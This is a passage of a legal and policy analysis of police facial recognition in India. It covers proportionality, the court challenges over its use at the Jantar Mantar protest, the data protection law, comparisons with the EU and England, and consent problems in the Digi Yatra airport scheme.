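In the Aadhaar judgment, the Court asked whether an alternative achieves the aim in a real and substantial manner, without requiring it to work exactly as well as the measure it would replace. The Court then compared the effects on the right. Barricades and officers may well be enough if the aim is to keep a protest peaceful. The police have a better case if the aim is to catch fugitives, because a barricade cannot recognise a wanted man.

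Catching fugitives, however, would justify only a short list. Delhi Police used a much broader one, since most of the people flagged fell into the catch-all category of offences. A list restricted to people with outstanding warrants for serious crimes would serve the same purpose and flag far fewer people. The software would still have to scan the whole crowd, so a shorter list would reduce the intrusion but not remove it.

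The government has also said that it has other ways of identifying people. At a hearing on 3 August, a lawyer told the Supreme Court that facial recognition was the only way the government could have identified the protesters. Mehta answered that it was "not just facial recognition but social media and other things too", as LiveLaw (2026) reported. His answer makes facial recognition look less necessary, but it also shows that banning it would not make protesters anonymous.

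In *Anuradha Bhasin*, a 2020 case about internet shutdowns in Kashmir, the Supreme Court held that the state must consider the least restrictive measure before it imposes a restriction. The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) reports that Rahim's petition cites an RTI reply in which Delhi Police confirmed that they had made no privacy impact assessment. The lack of an assessment makes it difficult for the police to show that they looked for a less restrictive alternative, though it does not prove that one existed.

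Necessity is easier to establish for a NAFRS search after a serious crime. The offence has already happened, and a detective who has a clear picture of a killer but no name may have few other leads. Bhandari and Jain's chapter is less persuasive on these searches because it discusses them together with the scanning of protests.

### The effect on protest

The last step weighs the benefit against the harm to rights, and Bhandari and Jain see much of that harm in the effect on protest. A person in a large crowd is normally anonymous. If protesters know or fear that the police can identify them, they may censor what they say or stay away. The risk is greatest for journalists, activists and members of vulnerable communities, who may face harassment or arbitrary detention if identified.

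The chapter places these freedoms under Articles 19(1)(a) and (d) of the constitution. Article 19(1)(a) protects speech, but 19(1)(d) protects free movement within India. Peaceful assembly is in 19(1)(b), which Rahim cites correctly. The correction strengthens Bhandari and Jain's argument, because the state can restrict assembly only by law, and the restrictions must be reasonable and in the interests of public order or of India's sovereignty and integrity. The lack of a statute is therefore a problem under Article 19 as well as under the right to privacy.

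Free movement is also relevant. Rahim says that cameras near the entrances would have captured people who were only walking from Connaught Place, the nearby shopping district. He also relies on Justice Subba Rao's dissent in *Kharak Singh*, which argued that a person under surveillance cannot move freely. He says the Court approved that dissent in *Puttaswamy*.

Nobody knows how strongly facial recognition deters Indian protesters. Bhandari and Jain give reasons to expect a deterrent effect but don't measure it. Rahim calls the effect at Jantar Mantar "actual and manifest", yet by his own account the crowd peaked at more than 10,000. The protest ended only after the education minister resigned. Surveillance did not stop the protest, but the size of the crowd doesn't show how many people, if any, it kept away.

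Delhi Police wrote on X that they had not "restricted anyone's freedom through the use of facial recognition technology", according to Kyabram Free Press. The police say the system holds data only on people accused of serious offences. If so, it cannot identify a student who has never been in trouble, and that student should have less to fear from it than Bhandari and Jain suggest.

But she cannot check what the system holds, and whether she is deterred depends on what she believes. In 2019 Delhi Police were already using a set of faces taken from protest footage, so she might reasonably expect that attending one protest could put her face in the set used at the next. The alleged threats to send pictures to parents and universities would have made that fear worse. Aishe Ghosh's petition also alleges, according to The News Minute, that police kept filming women in rain-soaked clothes. Neither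 the threats nor the filming requires facial recognition, but both affect how far a protester will trust a police assurance about it.

### Safeguards

A law with a good purpose can still fail if it lacks safeguards against abuse. In 1996 the Supreme Court laid down rules on who could authorise a phone tap and who would review it, even though a statute already permitted tapping. Bhandari and Jain find no comparable safeguards for facial recognition. They also worry about the security of the databases, because hackers broke into the website of Maharashtra's Criminal Investigation Department in 2020.

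Rahim gives more recent examples. He cites a press report in which a senior Delhi officer said the police followed no guidelines on how long to keep data during the protests, and that footage might stay on their systems indefinitely. Officers also filmed on their own phones, outside any official system. No published agreement governs what CP PLUS, which supplied the Ikshana van, may do with the data. Rahim adds that protesters saw no signs telling them about the cameras, although in 2020 the Court ordered police stations to put up such signs for their own cameras.

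The police told the Supreme Court that they do not keep profiles of everyone present. Even if that is true, they could keep the video and run it through the software again next year against a longer list, unless there is a date by which it must be deleted.

### The cases in court

S.Q. Masood brought the earliest of the three main challenges, in Telangana, after the police photographed him in the street. He says he had refused to take off his mask, according to JURIST's *India court directs government to reply to policing and facial recognition technology* (2022). He then tried to find out the legal basis for the photograph and what the police might do with it. In January 2022 the Telangana High Court issued notice, which requires the state government to respond. His case tests the legality argument well because the police were dealing with one man, not controlling a crowd.

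Ghosh went to the Delhi High Court during the Jantar Mantar protest and continued her case after the protest ended. According to Kyabram Free Press, she wants the court to declare mass surveillance of protesters unconstitutional, order the police to destroy the personal data they collected, and have guidelines drawn up for surveillance technology. On 27 July her side argued that the surveillance was disproportionate and asked for broader disclosure of the state's policies.

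According to Brut's *Why Is Delhi Police Using AI Surveillance At The Jantar Mantar Protest?*, Mehta called her petition "luxury litigation". The judges asked whether the police had a standard operating procedure for protest sites. Such a procedure would help the government's case on safeguards, but there would still be no statute.

Rahim filed his petition in the Supreme Court on 28 July. He asks the Court to stop facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a valid law. If the Court refuses, he wants the police to commission a data protection impact assessment before every deployment. He also wants them to disclose their databases, match threshold and contracts, and to let people who were at the protest see and delete their data. The two companies that supplied the van and the smart glasses would have to delete the data they hold and could not use it to train their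 products. Much of his reasoning resembles Bhandari's, but she is not among the five lawyers the petition names as its drafters.

On 13 August a bench of Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justices Joymalya Bagchi and V. Mohana agreed to hear Rahim's case together with earlier petitions on the issue, The Pioneer reported. At the hearing five days later, his counsel, Menaka Guruswamy, objected that the police collect everyone's picture, regardless of whom they are looking for. The Chief Justice raised the possibility of a committee first giving an opinion, which the Court would then examine, according to LiveLaw. A committee could establish how the system works and what is in the database, but only the judges can settle the legal question of whether the police may use it without a statute.

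On 3 November 2026 the Supreme Court issued notice on a plea against facial surveillance at designated protest sites. Debby Jain (2026) reports in *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?* that Justice Bagchi asked what expectation of privacy is reasonable in a public place. If the judges decide that a protester can reasonably expect the police not to look up her face, the government will need a statute. Most of the proportionality argument against scanning protests will fail if they decide instead that she gave up that expectation by joining the crowd.

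## The rules she asks for, and the case of Digi Yatra

Bhandari and Jain end their chapter by asking for binding law on police use of AI, but they say little about what the law should contain. They also don't discuss Digi Yatra, the airport scheme that is the best-known Indian example of facial recognition people can, at least officially, refuse.

### What Bhandari has proposed

Bhandari and Jain want better policing before more technology. They accept that India urgently needs to reduce crime, especially against women, but argue that even accurate AI would not fix what is wrong with its police. They would put more officers on the streets, particularly women, make it easier for women to approach the police, and improve the courts.

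In one of their examples, police in Lucknow announced in January 2021 that five cameras would alert the nearest station when a woman's expression showed distress. Bhandari and Jain cite a review of more than 1,000 studies that found no reliable link between facial expressions and emotions. The police also never made clear which expressions would trigger an alert. Patrols would probably help a frightened woman more than these cameras, but they would do less to identify an unknown suspect from a photograph. Better policing can therefore only partly replace face searches.

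Where the police do use AI, Bhandari and Jain want laws and technical specifications, drawn up in consultation with civil society. They object to relying on ethical norms that nobody can enforce and the public often does not know about. NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank, published such norms in 2021 as principles for responsible AI. It then funded *Responsible AI for All* (2023), in which the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy applied the principles to facial recognition. The paper says that use of the technology should be voluntary and that efficiency alone does not justify it. Scanning the crowd at a protest does not meet the first condition, but the paper does not bind the police, and NITI Aayog disclaims responsibility for the opinions in it.

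The chapter does not say what the technical specifications should cover. Digi Yatra's policy requires face readers to meet an international standard for face images, which includes guidance on how to take the picture, but a good picture does not guarantee a correct match. For police searches, a useful specification would set a maximum false positive rate, measured on Indian faces at the threshold and database size the police use. Vidhi made a similar recommendation for Digi Yatra, that a named agency publish standards on bias and errors.

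Bhandari and Jain note that governments abroad are imposing bans, moratoriums or strict rules, but they do not ask for a moratorium in India. Bhandari is not known to have called for one elsewhere. The Internet Freedom Foundation, for which she is counsel, proposes one in *Lessons from the International Debate on Facial Recognition*, but she need not share her client's position. Her legal argument still points towards a halt. If the police need a statute and have none, they should stop using facial recognition until Parliament passes one.

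### Private suppliers

Police forces buy much of this technology from companies that face almost no specific regulation. Bhandari and Jain name the Indian start-ups Staqu, Innefu and FaceTagr, and say there is little public information on how these companies developed their products. They write that it is also unclear whether companies check for human rights violations that could follow from police use of their technology. They cite a study by the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which found that human rights were not an important consideration for 200 leading companies. This finding is a reason to ask the three start-ups about their practices, but it is not evidence of what those practices are.

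Bhandari and Jain's main cautionary example is Clearview AI, an American company that copied about three billion photographs from the web without the knowledge of the people in them and built a database that US police forces searched. According to reports the chapter cites, New York's police sidestepped their own rules against an unsupervised store of face images and on who could have access. Officers used the app for personal purposes and shared data with immigration enforcement. Bhandari and Jain concede that India may have no direct parallel, but the New York case still shows how little internal police rules can achieve when a company offers officers an easy way round them.

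Low prices can also weaken scrutiny. *Why India can’t let private sector develop facial recognition tech*, an opinion piece in ThePrint, argues that venture-backed companies can discount their systems and promote police use without any public input.

In August 2026 Rahim's counsel, Menaka Guruswamy, told the Supreme Court that private companies were hosting the data from the smart glasses and the van at Jantar Mantar, The Pioneer reported. The glasses reportedly work offline, so their maker doesn't have to receive any data. Only the contracts and an inspection of the equipment could show whether companies host the data. Bhandari and Jain call for a serious re-examination of companies' role, but they do not propose specific duties, such as a human rights assessment before each sale.

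### What the data protection law changes

Bhandari and Jain wrote that the lack of a law on facial recognition mattered more because India had no data protection law. Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023. Under it, an organisation generally needs a person's consent to process their data, and that consent must be free, specific, informed and given by a clear affirmative action. The organisation must also keep the data secure and erase it once it has served its purpose. The state can process data without consent for a number of its functions.

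The police are exempt from most of these duties. Section 17 lifts the rules on notice, consent and erasure, and the individual's right to see and correct data, when an organisation processes data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence. The organisation must still keep the data secure. The central government can also exempt a state body from the whole Act on grounds such as public order or the security of the state. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *AI, Surveillance and Privacy in India* contrasts this wide discretion with the stricter limits that European data protection law places on public authorities.

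The Act exempts the police from the duty to ask for consent but does not give them the power to scan faces, so they still lack the statute that Bhandari and Jain say they need.

Most of the Act is also not yet in force. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What India’s DigiYatra Reveals About the Architecture of Frictionless Travel* describes the Act and its rules as "now in force", but the government notified a staged timetable in November 2025. The sections that create the Data Protection Board took effect at once. The exemptions and the duties on consent, security and erasure were to follow after 18 months, in May 2027. One section already in force makes it easier for officials to refuse RTI requests involving personal information. This could make it harder to find out what happened to people the police flagged, though it should not protect a match threshold from disclosure.

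The DPDP Act will matter more for businesses. In *Profiling Customers Through Facial Recognition Linked To Aadhaar Raises Serious Privacy Concerns*, Thapliyal (2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the Delhi High Court had voiced concern about this practice. Until the Act's new duties start, companies remain under rules from 2011, which class biometric data as sensitive and give it extra protection. The Act has no such category.

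### A halt, a statute or a police policy

A study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi made the widest proposal for a halt, in comments on the NITI Aayog paper. Shukla, Chowdhury and colleagues ask in *Recommendations and Suggestions* for a statute and, until one is enacted, a nationwide moratorium on facial recognition for all purposes. That would stop police scanning at protests, but also Digi Yatra, the pensioners' app and facial recognition searches for missing children. Rahim asks for a halt only at peaceful assemblies.

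A halt would give the government a reason to legislate. It has had little reason so far, and seven years after the NAFRS tender, Parliament has still not passed a law on facial recognition. In the meantime, police would fail to solve some crimes, mostly in ordinary investigations, where face searches are most useful and where the Identification Act gives the police at least a partial legal basis. Rahim's narrower halt therefore looks better than a moratorium on all uses.

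The NITI Aayog paper found that laws on facial recognition typically restrict its purposes, require authorisation in advance, and impose safeguards such as record-keeping, human review and periodic assessment. Under such a law, Delhi Police would have had to name a permitted purpose and get approval before sending a van to Jantar Mantar, then record what happened after each match. The danger is a one-paragraph act that lets the police use the software "for public order", which would answer the objection that no law exists but change almost nothing at the protest site.

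The European Union's law is much stricter. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited police from using facial recognition to identify people in real time in public places, with narrow exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in a listed serious crime. A country that wants these exceptions must pass its own law, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. Police could be allowed to scan a crowd for a particular murder suspect, but not for everyone with a criminal record.

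Bar and Bench's *Surveillance without statute* contrasts these limits with India's use of software from Herta, a Spanish company. Maurya (2026), in *Facial Recognition In India*, likewise notes that Indian police are deploying systems that parts of Europe restrict. The EU's example shows that a legislature can restrict live scanning without banning every police face search.

Delhi Police prefer to set their own limits on facial recognition. In August they told the Supreme Court that the tool captures only people with criminal records (Debby Jain, 2026, *Facial Recognition Tool Only Captures Persons Having Criminal Records At Protests*). They can drop that limit whenever they like, just as they expanded their use of the technology beyond its original purpose of tracing missing children.

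The best argument for police policy comes from England, where the High Court in London upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition in *Thompson* on 21 April 2026. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* (2026), the claimants argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom they used the technology. They relied on the rights to privacy, expression and assembly in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court held that the policy constrained officers enough on all three questions for people to foresee how the police would use the technology.

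*Thompson* is of limited help to the Indian government because the claimants accepted that the police had the power to use the technology. Bhandari and Jain dispute that power in India. English police can rely on common-law powers and a published policy, but in India *Kharak Singh* requires a statute.

Delhi Police would also struggle to meet the English standard. In *Bridges* (2020), the English Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because their rules left officers too free to choose whom to look for and where. Delhi Police have published no rules for protest sites comparable to London's, and the list they used at Jantar Mantar was very broad. A detailed public policy would be a real improvement and could come within weeks, but under Indian law it cannot replace a statute.

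### How Digi Yatra works

Digi Yatra lets passengers pass airport checkpoints by showing their face instead of their documents. It went live on 1 December 2022. By November 2026 it had over 26.5 million users and had handled more than 110 million journeys at 39 airports, according to Lalitha (2026), in *Centre starts DigiYatra trial runs for international flyers in seven cities*.

A passenger usually enrols through an app with their Aadhaar identity and a photo of their face. The app creates a digital travel credential and keeps it in an encrypted wallet on the phone. Before a flight, the passenger shares the credential and flight details with the departure airport, and the airline supplies its flight schedule and passenger list, according to ICAO's *DigiYatra Overview*. Cameras at the terminal entrance, security check and boarding gate then verify the passenger's face. Passengers who do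 not enrol, or whom the system fails to recognise, can show their documents to an officer.

Suresh Khadakbhavi, chief executive of the Digi Yatra Foundation, which runs the scheme, told MIT Sloan Management Review that it has never stored passengers' identities in a central database. "When there is no central database, there is nothing to hack," he said. The design reduces the risk, because a thief cannot steal every user's facial data from one place. But each airport receives a copy of the data for each journey, and those copies could be hacked.

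He also said that airports automatically delete the data within 24 hours of scheduled departure. But Digi Yatra's privacy guidelines let operators change the deletion setting for security reasons. Vidhi wanted an ethics committee to define any such exceptions in advance. According to Tech Policy Press' *Digi Yatra and the Defect in the Idea of Consent*, the scheme's 2021 policy also gives security agencies and other government bodies access to passenger data under whatever protocols apply at the time. These provisions don't show that any agency has obtained passengers' facial data, but they mean that deletion within 24 hours is not guaranteed.

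The foundation's ownership makes this hard to check. Biometric Update's *Digi Yatra app users face glitches, data privacy concerns* reported that the state-owned Airports Authority of India holds 26 per cent and five private airport operators hold the other 74 per cent. The RTI Act does not cover the foundation, so passengers cannot use the Act to demand security audits, even though the policy provides for these audits.

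A dispute between the foundation and Data Evolve, the Hyderabad firm that built the platform, supports Bhandari and Jain's concern about suppliers. Data Evolve claims to own software and data from the project, which the foundation denies. In March 2024 the Delhi High Court temporarily barred the firm from using or transferring any passenger data and told it to hand over access to the system. The order does not prove that Data Evolve held passengers' facial data, but it suggests that the judges took the possibility seriously, despite the foundation's assurance that there is no central store.

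### Whether passengers have a choice

Bhandari has no known published comment on Digi Yatra. The main objections come from passengers and the Internet Freedom Foundation, which wrote to the aviation ministry in April 2023. The foundation says airports are pushing people into enrolling, according to Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026). The India Forum's *Digi Yatra* (2024) also cites reports that staff had coerced or deceived passengers.

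Biometric Update's *Air travellers allegedly having biometrics enrolled in Digi Yatra without consent* reports that a passenger named Pattanayak read the small print on the screen while waiting in line and saw a security officer clicking the consent button for the family ahead of him without asking them. He clicked "no" when his turn came. In a survey described in Biometric Update's *Digi Yatra still ruffling feathers among air travelers, but keeps growing*, almost a third of enrolled passengers said they had been signed up without knowing it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but even a much lower share would be a great many passengers.

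Jyotiraditya Scindia, then the aviation minister, replied that staff must have passengers' consent before capturing their faces. Khadakbhavi traced the complaints to the kiosks where early passengers without the app could enrol for a single journey. He said that passengers had to accept a consent form at the kiosks, and that only a small minority of users now enrol at them. Earlier, when Digi Yatra ran at 13 airports, 52 per cent of passengers at Kolkata used it, and half of those users enrolled at kiosks. The move to the app should have reduced the problem, because it is harder for a guard to click a button on someone else's phone.

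Digi Yatra legally depends on consent. In its paper, Vidhi concluded that if the scheme became mandatory in any way, it would have to pass the proportionality test. Vidhi also objected to letting the "head of the family" consent for a spouse or dependent parents. A guard who clicks for a passenger is also consenting for someone else, and that click would not count as the passenger's own affirmative action under the DPDP Act.

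Khadakbhavi also denies that Digi Yatra is surveillance, saying that passengers come to the checkpoint "by your own free will" and that the system does not capture faces everywhere. He is right that this differs from scanning faces at a protest, if passengers can easily refuse. According to Tech Policy Press, airports put practical barriers in the way of people without the app. If the document lane is slow or hard to find, a passenger who is late for a flight has little choice.

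The NITI Aayog paper therefore recommended keeping manual checks in the long run, partly for people without smartphones. Airports also need them as a backup. When about 40 Digi Yatra workers at Surat airport went on strike over unpaid wages in late 2025, the face gates shut and staff had to check passengers by hand. The government plans to add 25 more airports to the scheme in 2027 and to extend it to international flights after trials that end in December 2026.
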